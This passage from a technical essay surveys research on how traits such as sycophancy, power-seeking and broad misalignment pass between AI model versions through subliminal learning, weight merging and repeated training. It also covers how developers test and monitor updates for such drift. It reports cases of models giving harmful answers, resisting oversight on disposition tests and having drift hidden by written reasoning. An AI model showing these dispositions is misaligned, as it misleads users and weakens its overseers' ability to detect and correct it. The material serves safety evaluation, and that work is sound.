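2. The teacher continues 30,000 number sequences.
3. A filter removes every answer that is not a correctly formatted list of numbers, and the researchers keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. A "student", which is a fresh copy of the same model without the prompt, learns to imitate these lists.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal and compare it with a control student, whose numbers came from a teacher without the prompt.

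Cloud and colleagues found that both animal preferences and misaligned behaviour could pass from a teacher model to a student trained on its numbers, code or written reasoning. A replication by van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the effect for animals and extended it to people. After training on numbers from a Qwen teacher told to love Donald Trump, the student named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers told to love those animals, and Ministral 8B showed almost no effect. Van der Weijden and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell a biased teacher's numbers from control numbers, and it did little better than guessing.

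Part of the signal can lie in how often each number appears. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced a teacher's numbers with random draws that had the same overall frequencies. The random numbers kept 40–92% of the effect in small Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models. According to *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), such faint signals can matter because each example is, on average, slightly more probable for a model with the teacher's preference than for one without it. Over thousands of examples, these differences add up to a measurable change in the student.

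Filtering the training data may not remove a trait inherited from an earlier model. OpenAI sensibly removed examples with creature words, but *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which a preference persisted after researchers removed the target word from the training signal. Filtering may even add to the problem. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) raises the possibility that the trait depends on which examples the filter keeps. Every remaining example could then pass inspection while the dataset as a whole still carried the trait.

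Some traits pass less easily from teacher models to student models. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), a teacher's hidden habit of refusing whenever a trigger appeared passed weakly or not at all to students trained on its written answers, but much more strongly to students trained on its probabilities for each possible next word.

Developers may also be able to find a hidden trait in a dataset before training on it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search for a system prompt that would make the original model likely to produce the dataset. Given only the numbers, their method found a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Nobody knows how well it would work on a production dataset with many sources and many weak traits.

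### How much a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues attributed the transfer to teacher and student starting from the same weights. The teacher is the original model plus a small change, and a student that copies any of the teacher's outputs tends to move in the same direction. They proved a version of this for a single, sufficiently small training step. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports the need for shared starting weights, since three animal preferences failed to pass between Qwen and OLMo in either direction.

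Tang and colleagues tested the condition more finely, with many combinations of training settings. They counted how often a student preferred the target animal more than every control student did, and by how much its probability of naming the animal rose in those cases:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
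| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer therefore does not require a shared starting model, but it is far weaker without one. Successive versions of an assistant often come from the same base model, so the effect should be strongest in incremental updates. Training on answers from another developer's model, as in Google DeepMind's experiment with Gemini 3 Flash, is safer in this respect but not completely safe. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered ordinary text, which can carry more meaning than numbers.

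The main objection is that the effect may depend on how researchers usually train the student. To save compute, many use LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest with additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the training prompt but only 12.9% without that prompt, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

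The title of that paper now looks too strong, because Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights of a Pythia model, though one with only 160 million parameters. Cloud and colleagues found reliable transfer in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains them. It is still unclear how much transfer a large developer should expect from an ordinary update.

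### Traits that pass through choices and scores

A judge model can pass on a preference without writing any of the training data. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral student model wrote five number lists for each prompt, and a judge model with a favourite animal determined which list counted as better and which as worse. Training on these pairs moved the student towards the judge's animal, and training with the labels swapped moved it away. In some cases the effect grew in a second round.

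In this design, the researchers first subtracted a neutral judge's scores, which made the hidden preference unusually easy to pick up. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, instead used the unadjusted scores as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. They tried 48 combinations of student, type of judge, kind of text and pair of animals, and found clear transfer in 17. The shifts were small, on the order of a 7% change in the relative likelihood of two animals' names, and often did not show in the student's answers. They detected no transfer with judges from another model family. A developer worried about this kind of transfer could therefore choose a judge unrelated to the assistant, though such a judge can still have an open preference for flattery.

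### What happens over several generations

A trait can weaken as it passes from one model to the next. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* describes a ten-generation experiment in which each generation was a fresh copy of Qwen trained only on filtered numbers generated by its predecessor. The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer, the next generation in 55.6% and the tenth in 21.1%. When the researchers removed the default system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its internal activations still showed the shift associated with the trait on every test prompt. The researchers chose two of the three lineages because their teachers produced plenty of usable data, so other lineages might lose the trait faster.

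In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) studied traits that were openly visible in the training data. They gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, and trained a fresh copy on each predecessor's answers to everyday dilemmas. The traits mostly held steady or faded. In a variant that used free-form documents and covered three of the traits, the trait rose by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in only 12 of 270 runs. Growth was also sensitive to small changes in training. A superstitious optimism that grew when the first model learned from 24 examples died out when it learned from 26.

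Preference training gave a different result. Roe and colleagues treated the latest model's answers as better than the original model's and continued training from the latest weights. Superstitious optimism and a mystical, effusive tone grew with each cycle and became extreme in some runs. When each cycle restarted from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. This agrees with the formula for repeated rounds, because continuing from the latest weights also moved the reference model. However, the researchers assumed that users always prefer the newer answers, and they did not include sycophancy in this part of the experiment.

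Training on old answers usually keeps a trait at about the same strength or weakens it. For the trait to grow, something has to favour it. This is evidence against the last step of OpenAI's loop, fine-tuning on old answers, as a full explanation for GPT-5.5's goblin mentions. That step could have preserved the habit, but its growth is easier to explain by a reward that still favoured goblins or a selection step that kept the most playful answers.

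## Merging separately trained branches

A new version can also inherit from several models. A developer trains branches from one checkpoint, perhaps one on mathematics, one on safety and one on tone, and combines their weights into a single model. Teams can work on the branches in parallel and drop one without retraining the others. The merged model is the same size as each branch, so it takes no more compute to run.

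For Llama 3, Meta averaged models trained with different data or settings at each stage of post-training, reward models included. Cohere built its 2025 model Command A by merging experts trained separately on areas such as code, mathematics and safety. Google's report on its Gemma 3 models, from the same year, lists improved versions of two merging methods, WARM and WARP, among the techniques in their reinforcement learning. (OpenAI's word "combined" leaves open whether the April update to GPT-4o was another case.)

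The alternative to merging is to mix all the data and train once. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 merging methods with three data-mixing methods for making assistants helpful, honest and harmless at the same time. Merging generally did better, and the paper's own merging method beat the data mixtures by 2–5%.

### Why averaging weights works

Averaging two networks trained from scratch usually ruins both, because they can store the same ability in different weights. Branches fine-tuned from one pre-trained model stay close enough together that the models on the straight line between them also work. Researchers call this linear mode connectivity. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, observed it in reward models. For two branches with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ and any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

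$$\text{Acc}\big((1-\lambda)\theta_1 + \lambda\theta_2\big) \;\ge\; (1-\lambda)\,\text{Acc}(\theta_1) + \lambda\,\text{Acc}(\theta_2)$$

where Acc is accuracy on a test. An equal blend of two models that score 70% and 80% should therefore score at least 75%. This is an observation rather than a theorem, and it concerns only what the test measures. A habit outside the test can fade or grow along the line without anyone noticing.

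The merging procedures are easiest to describe with task vectors. If $\theta_0$ is the common starting point, the task vector of branch $i$ is $\delta_i = \theta_i - \theta_0$, the total change training made to the weights.

- Plain averaging adds the mean of the task vectors to the starting point.
- Task arithmetic adds or subtracts task vectors with chosen weights. Subtracting one can weaken a trait, but *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that strong subtraction often damages fluency and cautious merging may leave the problem in place. Subtracting the task vector of safety training can also undo that training.
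- Spherical interpolation moves along an arc instead of a straight line, so that the merged change is as large as the change in each branch.
- Interpolation back to the start keeps only a fraction $\eta$ of the merged change, like the blended starting points that Wolf and colleagues tested.

Interpolating back towards an earlier checkpoint can recover abilities that training damaged. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, blended finished assistants with their base models. Post-training had made the assistants badly overconfident, and some blends corrected much of this. The best blends of the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models also beat the finished assistants by more than four percentage points on a hard knowledge test. But toxicity rose as the blend moved towards the base model, because interpolation removes wanted changes along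 with unwanted ones.

### WARP's three stages

Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, merge weights at three points in every round of reinforcement learning:

1. While a branch trains, its reference model is a running average of its own weights, made up at each step of 99% of the old average and 1% of the current weights. The reference therefore moves, and the KL penalty loosens as training goes on.
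2. Spherical interpolation merges two or more branches, layer by layer. The branches differ only in the order in which they saw the prompts.
3. The merged model moves back towards the round's starting point, usually keeping 30% of the change ($\eta=0.3$). The result is the starting point for the next round.

For two branches, the second stage computes

$$\theta_0 + \frac{\sin[(1-\lambda)\Omega]}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta_1 + \frac{\sin[\lambda\Omega]}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta_2$$

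where $\Omega$ is the angle between the task vectors. In these experiments the angle was close to 90°, so an equal merge multiplied each task vector by 0.71, whereas plain averaging would have multiplied it by 0.5. Spherical interpolation gave higher rewards than plain averaging, while plain averaging kept the model closer to where it began.

The researchers ran five rounds on a Gemma model with about 7 billion parameters. In side-by-side comparisons with the open model Mixtral, where 0.5 means slightly better and 1 means better, the Gemma model's score rose from 0.13 after one round to 0.18 after three, then fell to 0.16 after four and 0.17 after five. A single branch without merging scored 0.07. On school mathematics problems, the third-round model solved 66.8%, compared with 55.6% for Google's own release of the same size.

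These are measures of quality. Apart from an appendix on a possible bias towards long answers, the paper does not track any particular disposition through the rounds. Ramé and colleagues do write that such a procedure would need repeated safety assessments.

### Four branches and one quirk

Suppose a developer trains four branches from the same checkpoint. All four learn a trait, such as a slight readiness to agree with users, because the same reward model scored them all. One branch also picks up a quirk from its own data, such as a fondness for goblins. Let $c$ be the full change that the shared trait makes to a branch's weights and $q$ the full change that the quirk makes, and assume that behaviour changes in proportion to the change in weights.

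A plain average contains all of $c$ and a quarter of $q$. Interpolating halfway back to the start leaves $0.5c$ and $0.125q$, and this model starts the next round. If every branch learns $c$ in full again and none learns $q$, each round adds another $0.5c$. The quirk stays at $0.125q$ because the merged model and the round's starting point both contain that amount, so interpolating between them doesn't change it.

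| Stage | Plain averaging | Spherical interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| Merge of four branches | $1c$ and $0.25q$ | $1.98c$ and $0.38q$ to $0.57q$ |
| Halfway back to the start | $0.5c$ and $0.125q$ | $0.99c$ and $0.19q$ to $0.28q$ |
| After three such rounds | $1.5c$ and $0.125q$ | $2.96c$ and $0.19q$ to $0.28q$ |

Merging preserves traits that all the branches share and dilutes those found in only one. A shared trait and a quirk may be equally strong in the branch that has both, but after three rounds of plain averaging, the shared trait is 12 times as strong as the quirk.

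The larger figures for spherical interpolation come from geometry. Four perpendicular vectors of equal length average to a vector half as long, and spherical interpolation restores the full length, which roughly doubles everything in the merge. WARP merges more than two branches by adding them one at a time, so with four branches the first two get a weight of 0.57 each, the third 0.46 and the last 0.38. The near-doubling happens only if $c$ is a small part of what each branch learned. If the branches had learned nothing else, their task vectors would be identical, and the result would be $1c$ under either method. The near-doubling probably explains some of WARP's higher rewards, since pursuing the reward is what its branches have in common. If that reward slightly favours flattery, spherical interpolation should strengthen the flattery too.

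Interpolating towards the start of each round doesn't undo what earlier rounds taught. To undo that, the developer has to interpolate towards the original checkpoint. With plain averaging and halfway interpolation to the original in every round, $0.875c$ and $0.03q$ would remain after three rounds, and $c$ would never exceed its strength in a single branch. A quirk that returns every round, perhaps because one team keeps using the same reward signal, would reach $0.375q$ after three rounds with interpolation to each round's own start.

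Merging can shrink a quirk's effect on behaviour more than it shrinks the weight change behind it. Suppose the starting checkpoint accepts false premises 5% of the time, and the quirk raises this to 30% in one branch. If averaging the weights averages the log-odds, the plain merge keeps a quarter of the change in log-odds and accepts false premises 8.2% of the time. That is a rise of 3.2 points, only about an eighth of the branch's 25-point rise.

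WARM applies the same principle to reward models. Several copies learn from the same comparisons in different orders and with slightly different settings, so each memorises different mislabelled examples, and averaging the copies weakens those errors. In summarisation experiments, an assistant trained with an averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model, as judged by an automatic stand-in for human preferences. As with repeated rounds, averaging does not remove a bias that the raters share.

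Merging more branches can also add noise. Yang and colleagues merged 3, 6, 9 and 12 models and found that filtering out extreme weight changes helped more as the number of models rose. They attribute this to noise in the preference data, which builds up across the merged models.

### Merging compared with training on everything at once

How the developer divides the reward signals between branches matters as much as the merging method. In the earlier example with a primary signal and three additions, training on all four in one run raised false agreement from 20% to 23.4%. If the developer instead trains three branches, each with the primary signal and one addition, each branch ends at 8.4%, and so does their average. Averaging keeps the primary signal at full strength because it is in every branch, but reduces each addition to a third of its strength. If each signal gets its own branch,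 the average is 20.8%, because averaging then dilutes the primary signal too.

A merged model can pass a test that a jointly trained one would fail. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) found an ability that was weaker in merged models than in a jointly trained one. They studied "activation oracles", models trained to answer questions about the internal activity of another model. In 23.7% of cases, an oracle trained on two tasks together could extract a secret word that the other model had learned to conceal. Oracles trained on only one of the tasks succeeded in at most 9.5% of cases, and merges of the two in at most 12.6%. The ability seems to depend on training on both tasks at once. A developer who merges branches to test changes without a full training run, then retrains on all the data for release, has to test the retrained model as well.

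### When only one branch has the trait

In the same paper, Zhou and Rodolà tested how merging affects misbehaviour. They used versions of Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA adapters trained on bad medical advice or risky financial advice. The models' original weights were unchanged. Like the models that Dubiński and colleagues studied, these versions had become broadly misaligned, giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Zhou and Rodolà merged each adapter either with a harmless one, scaled to the same size, or with the adapter trained on the other kind of bad advice.

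For the Qwen model with bad medical advice, this much of the broad misalignment remained:

| Weight of the partner | Harmless partner | Misaligned partner |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 89% |
| 20% | 62% | 91% |
| 30% | 37% | 83% |
| 40% | 10% | 96% |
| 50% | 1% | 95% |

The right-hand column fits the four-branch example well. The two adapters were trained on different subjects, but both had acquired the broad misalignment, and it survived at every merging weight. In the other column, the trait faded much faster than the example predicts. At equal weights, the merged model kept half of the adapter's change but showed almost none of the behaviour. Treating behaviour as proportional to the merging weights therefore overstates how much of a quirk survives, at least for traits like this one.

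The narrow harm survived merging better than the broad harm. With the harmless partner weighted at 40%, the Qwen model kept 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice but only 10% of its broad misalignment. Across the four bad adapters and seven weights, the narrow harm survived significantly better in 22 of 28 comparisons, and the broad misalignment did so in none. The pattern was the same with two other harmless partners. A developer who merges in a suspect branch and then checks the result with general questions may miss that the model still gives dangerous medical advice.

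How often this would matter in practice depends on how much weight the merge gives the bad branch. Both harms were nearly gone when that branch had half the weight, so they would probably vanish in an equal merge of four branches, where each gets a quarter. A merge is dangerous when it gives the bad branch most of the weight. The experiments covered only adapters, and merging all of a model's parameters could work differently.

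### When one branch changed more than the others

Merging branches in equal shares doesn't guarantee them equal influence, because some move further from the starting model than others. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained two branches of a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, adjusting all the weights. One learned to rate how harmful a medical prompt is on a four-level scale, and the other learned to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into helping with something harmful. The researchers then merged the branches in equal shares, trying four methods. Before merging, one of these methods, TIES, drops small changes and picks a single direction for any weight that the branches changed in opposite directions.

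| Model | Harm rated correctly | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Harm-rating branch | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Refusal branch | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |

The merged model kept its refusal behavior but lost the ability to judge harm, a task on which guessing would have been correct for 25% of prompts. The two task vectors were almost perpendicular, so the branches' weight changes did not oppose each other. But the refusal branch had trained on about 262,000 examples, compared with 9,000 for the harm-rating branch, and its weight changes were four to five times as large in every layer.

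Size doesn't fully explain the result. When Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal branch on 9,000 examples, the plain average still rated only 10.5% of prompts correctly, and it now refused only 58.8% of jailbreaks. Half of a task vector may be too little for a skill as specific as rating harm, which would fit how quickly the traits faded in Zhou and Rodolà's experiment.

Because of a software setting, a developer can also select one merging method and get another. The researchers tried spherical interpolation, but their tool applied it to the full weights. These are nearly parallel in all branches, so the tool fell back to plain averaging. The WARP experiments likewise showed that spherical interpolation makes little difference unless the developer applies it to the task vectors.

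In an incremental update, a quirk from a branch with a lot of data or aggressive training can therefore dominate a merge even if that branch nominally has only a quarter of the weight. This may also explain why studies of safety in merged models disagree. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud et al., 2024), cited by Choudhary and colleagues, showed that merging one misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise the safety of the result. Yet in one of Zhou and Rodolà's tests without rescaling, a strongly aligned adapter with only 10% of the weight removed both the broad and the narrow harm. The effect of a single model on a merge's safety depends on how far training has moved each model and how much weight each gets.

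Developers can also use merging deliberately to protect safety. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues merged a specialist model's task vector with one from safety training, which produced a model that was safer than the specialist and still useful in its field. *SafeMERGE* describes a more selective method for models that lost some of their safety during fine-tuning. It merges in layers from a safety-trained model only where the fine-tuned layers deviate from what safe behaviour requires. Both methods require a model known to be safe, which a developer merging four new branches may not have.

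### What to test in a merged model

The developer has to test the merged model, because good results for the branches don't guarantee good results for the merged one. In Choudhary and colleagues' experiment, a branch that rated 77% of prompts correctly contributed almost nothing to the merge. The merged model still refused most jailbreaks, so it would have passed a test of refusal alone.

General tests of the merged model aren't enough either, since a branch's narrow behaviour can remain after the broader signs of trouble disappear. The developer also needs questions for each branch on the subject that branch was trained on. These can take little effort to write. The medical questions in Zhou and Rodolà's study were eight general questions adapted to a medical setting. For example, a request for a quick way to make money became the same request from a doctor. The researchers wrote the financial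 set themselves in the same way.

Testing each branch before the merge is still worthwhile, because a quirk is easiest to see at full strength. In the example with false premises, the rise to detect is from 5% to 30% in the branch, but only from 5% to 8.2% in the merged model. To detect a trait that all four branches share, the developer has to compare them with the checkpoint from which the first round began, because they will all look normal if compared only with each other.

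## Testing a candidate for changed dispositions

To find out whether an update has changed a disposition, a developer has to give the old and new versions the same kinds of prompts and compare the answers. OpenAI had no such deployment test for sycophancy in April 2025. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the dispositions to check, and give each one its own prompts and its own score.
2. Write prompts on which the old version behaves well sometimes but not always, so that the rate can move in either direction.
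3. Have both versions answer under the same settings, several times per prompt.
4. Score all the answers with the same judge, usually another language model, and the same instructions.
5. Run the old version twice to see how much two results differ when the model is the same.
6. Compare the candidate with its predecessor and with a fixed ancestor, an old version that the developer keeps unchanged.

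Poorly chosen prompts can make a model look harder to sway than it is. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) asked six older models whether hotel reviews were genuine and then disagreed with their verdicts. GPT-4.1 abandoned a correct verdict least often, in 13% of trials. But it had initially called 92.5% of the reviews genuine, so few of its verdicts could change to "genuine".

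A model that gives way to users 20% of the time could score 0% on a test that looks only at its most likely answer. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) sampled 20 answers per question to test for this behavior.

### Why every release can pass

In the earlier example of repeated rounds, the rate at which a model accepts false premises rises from 5% to 19.1% in five rounds. Suppose the team tests each version on 400 independent prompts. If two versions have rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and each answers $n$ prompts, the difference between them is significant at the 95% level when it exceeds

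$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

The table shows the result if every test happens to measure the true rate. All differences are in percentage points, calculated from unrounded rates.

| Round | Rate | Rise since previous version | Rise needed for an alarm | Rise since original | Rise needed for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6% | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 8.8% | 2.1 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
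| 3 | 11.5% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 6.5 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 14.9% | 3.4 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 4.2 | 5.2 | 14.1 | 4.4 |

Each release passes when compared with its predecessor, even though the rate almost quadruples across the releases. Round 2 is borderline when compared with the original model, and by round 3 the gap is a clear 6.5 points.

Real measurements would scatter around these values. Each comparison with the predecessor has a 17–36% chance of raising an alarm, so the team would probably get one during the five rounds. But it would be a single marginal result among several passes, and easy to dismiss as noise. The comparison with the original has a 92% chance of raising an alarm in round 3 and is almost certain to raise one in later rounds.

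Halving the margin of error takes four times as many prompts. With 1,600 prompts per version, every step in the series is at least as large as its margin, though the first only barely. The team would need about 3,200 prompts per version for an 80% chance of detecting that first step, but only about 280 for the same chance of detecting the gap between round 3 and the original.

A cheaper improvement is to give both versions the same prompts and count the answers that changed. In round 3, the old version accepts about 35 of 400 false premises and the new one 46. Suppose 16 prompts changed from correction to acceptance and 5 changed the other way. If $b$ and $c$ are these two counts, the margin is

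$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

This gives 2.2 points instead of 4.2, so the rise of about 2.7 points is significant. Pairing works this well only if both versions tend to fail on the same prompts. Neighbouring post-training checkpoints of the OLMo and Tülu 3 models did so, which suggests that successive versions of an assistant often will too.

The prompts also have to be independent. Ten paraphrases of one question provide less information than ten different questions, and so do ten answers to one prompt. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas that account for such clusters, and according to *evalci* (2026), the correct standard errors can be more than three times as large as those researchers usually report. If clustering triples the variance, 400 prompts provide only as much information as 133 independent ones, and the margin in round 1 grows from 3.2 points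 to 5.6.

### Which old versions to keep

Drug researchers call this kind of slow decline bio-creep. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, describes how it happens. One trial shows that drug B is not much worse than drug A, another shows that drug C is not much worse than drug B, and small losses can build up without any trial detecting them. The article's remedy is to base the permitted loss partly on the original trials against a placebo.

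Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated successive updates to medical software that makes yes-or-no diagnoses. To be acceptable, an update had to improve either the share of sick patients identified or the share of healthy patients cleared, and could not worsen either by more than 5 points. In one simulation, each update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating which one got worse. Both measures declined when the approval policy compared each update only with the last approved version. Policies that compared each update with every previously approved version limited the decline.

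Comparing only with the first version isn't enough either. In another simulation, the proposed models improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. A policy that compared each model only with the first did about as badly as approving everything, because a late model could lose most of the earlier gains and still beat the first one. Comparing with the last approved version gave the best average performance here, because the stricter policies required stronger evidence before approving any update, including good ones.

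An assistant's developer can therefore add a second ancestor to the comparison whenever a version is clearly better than the original. If one release lowers the rate at which the assistant accepts false premises from 5% to 2%, the developer should also compare later candidates with that release. Otherwise the rate could climb back to 5% without the comparison with the original showing any decline.

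The team must keep the ancestor runnable, because its old scores can't be compared with the candidate's if the judge or the testing software changes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends rerunning at least a sample of the tests on the ancestor. If the ancestor now fails too, the team should hold the release until it knows why. The team also needs a record of what it meant to change in each release, since differences from the ancestor include intended changes as well as drift.

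### A test with known precision

In October 2026, Kaplan published a behavioural test of three dispositions, along with measurements of the test's precision. Thirty questions on self-interest, each in six paraphrases, test whether a model declines access, resources or influence that its task does not require. Another 30 questions, also in six paraphrases each, test whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and 35 harmful requests test whether it refuses. A separate language model classifies the answers.

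The first check was a null test, in which each model answered every question twice. The two self-interest results typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference was significant in two of 40 model configurations, which is what chance alone would produce. When Kaplan ran the classifier again on the same answers, it gave them the same label 98.5% of the time. Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness, so adding questions would improve the test more than using a better classifier would.

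Kaplan uses this noise to calculate the minimum detectable drift, the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time, which equals 2.8 standard errors. For self-interest, it was about 3 points in the most favourable case and 6.5 to 11 points in the others, so even this careful test would often miss a single step of the series above. When the test detects no change, Kaplan reports how large an undetected change could be. Llama 3.1 8B's self-interest score moved by only 2.2 points after fine-tuning on correct medical advice, but the data are compatible with a decline of up to 8.6 points.

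Kaplan then created drift of known strength by fine-tuning Llama and Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason in writing before it answers, each on 6,000 medical questions with answers. The share of subtly harmful answers ranged from 0% to 100% across versions of the training set. Kaplan compared each resulting model with the one trained only on correct answers, because fine-tuning can change a model even when the content is good. Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points after training on correct answers alone.

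For Qwen, the results depended heavily on whether it reasoned first:

| Harmful share of training answers | Change in aligned answers, reasoning on | Change in aligned answers, reasoning off | Internal power-seeking reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

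The middle columns refer to self-interest. The last column shows how far the model's internal activations had moved, as a share of the movement at 100% harmful answers. A few sentences of reasoning hid most of the drift in the model trained on 75% harmful answers. A tester would have passed it with reasoning on, but with reasoning off the same weights gave aligned answers 30 points less often.

Misaligned reasoning led to an aligned answer in fewer than 2% of replies, so Qwen was not reasoning its way to a selfish conclusion and then disguising it. Kaplan suggests either that the training, which contained no written reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning, or that reasoning brings back the effects of its original safety training. In both cases, developers should test with reasoning on and off, because an operator who later shortens the reasoning to save money could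 expose a drift that the release test missed.

An overall score can also hide drift. In a preliminary run with seven dispositions, harmful training changed the combined score by −2.6 points, well within the noise. But the self-interest score worsened by about 18 points and the score for acceptance of oversight by about 16, though the oversight result was borderline. The run had few questions per disposition, so Kaplan wrote new ones for the main experiments, where the drop in the self-interest score was smaller (12 points) but clear.

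Kaplan also argues that the judge need not be more capable than the models, because its errors cancel if they are the same for both versions. They do cancel when nothing has changed, but they shrink real differences. A judge as unreliable as the false-agreement detector in the earlier example would measure the 6.5-point gap in round 3 as 4.9 points, just above the 4.4 points that would then be needed with 400 prompts.

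The method should carry over to incremental updates more easily than the numerical results. Kaplan tested two small models and induced the drift with deliberately bad data, and sycophancy appeared only in the preliminary run. The reasoning-on comparisons also used different server instances, and results for the same unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between instances. A team looking for small changes should run the old and new versions side by side.

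### Monitoring activations

Developers with access to a model's weights can also look for drift in its activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it processes text. Lambert describes persona vectors, which represent a trait as a direction in the space of these activations. To find the direction, researchers subtract the average activations for text that doesn't show the trait from the average for text that does.

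Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, used seven such directions, including honesty, power-seeking and sycophancy. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that encouraged it and five that discouraged it, and combined each prompt with 30 questions. The starting model's activations gave them the direction $d_t$ for trait $t$. They then ran 115 neutral prompts through every checkpoint and measured

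$$\Delta s_t = (\bar h_{\text{checkpoint}} - \bar h_{\text{start}})\cdot d_t$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. The starting model thus serves as a fixed ancestor.

A small statistical model learned to predict from these seven numbers how often a checkpoint would give misaligned answers. On three datasets it had not learned from, this predictor missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0% of safe ones. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, the predictor raised an alarm by the time the model's behaviour crossed the danger threshold.

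Two Llama runs had moved equally far along the main axis of change, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. Only the full set of seven traits distinguished the two.

Activations can also move for harmless reasons. When Kaplan applied the same code to Qwen, correct medical advice alone moved the power-seeking reading, and the harmful answers added a further shift about half as large. Developers therefore need to compare the readings with those from a model trained on similar but harmless data, which they rarely have for a real update. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor may also need recalibration for a new architecture or training method, and their experiments covered supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. They propose using it as a low-resource early warning, so that the team knows when to run a full behavioural test.

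### What sycophancy tests measure

The current tests measure different kinds of sycophancy:

- SycophancyEval, as *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) applies it, counts how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user asks whether it is sure.
- SycEval uses scripted objections of four strengths, from simple disagreement to a fake citation. It separates changes towards the correct answer from changes away from it.
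- SYCON Bench keeps up the pressure over several turns. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), it records how quickly a model changes its position and how often it shifts.
- ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy, such as validating the user's feelings, avoiding clear guidance or accepting a flawed framing of the problem. In the version that *Don't Blame The Preferences* describes, a model also fails if it absolves both people in a conflict, depending on who tells the story.
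- SycoDrift labels each claim by its validity, its stakes and how open the question is, so that agreeing with a user who is right does not count as sycophancy.

One-turn tests miss much of a model's sycophancy. In *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user talked to eight current models for ten turns, five on each side, and pressed for a particular answer. The models were sycophantic in between 26.2% (Grok 4.6) and 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the scenarios, and 94% of the failures came after the first reply. But even with 390 scenarios, repeating the same test changed the results by 3 to 5 percentage points. That is more than most of the steps in the series from 5% to 19.1%.

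The wording of a test can affect its results more than the update does. SycEval's results suggest that models give in more often when the user objects before the model answers than after. Gupta and colleagues noticed that, for the two weakest levels of objection, only the early version named a specific wrong answer. In their own tests, naming an answer raised the rate at which models followed the user by 14 to 50 percentage points. When both the early and late objections named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five setups.

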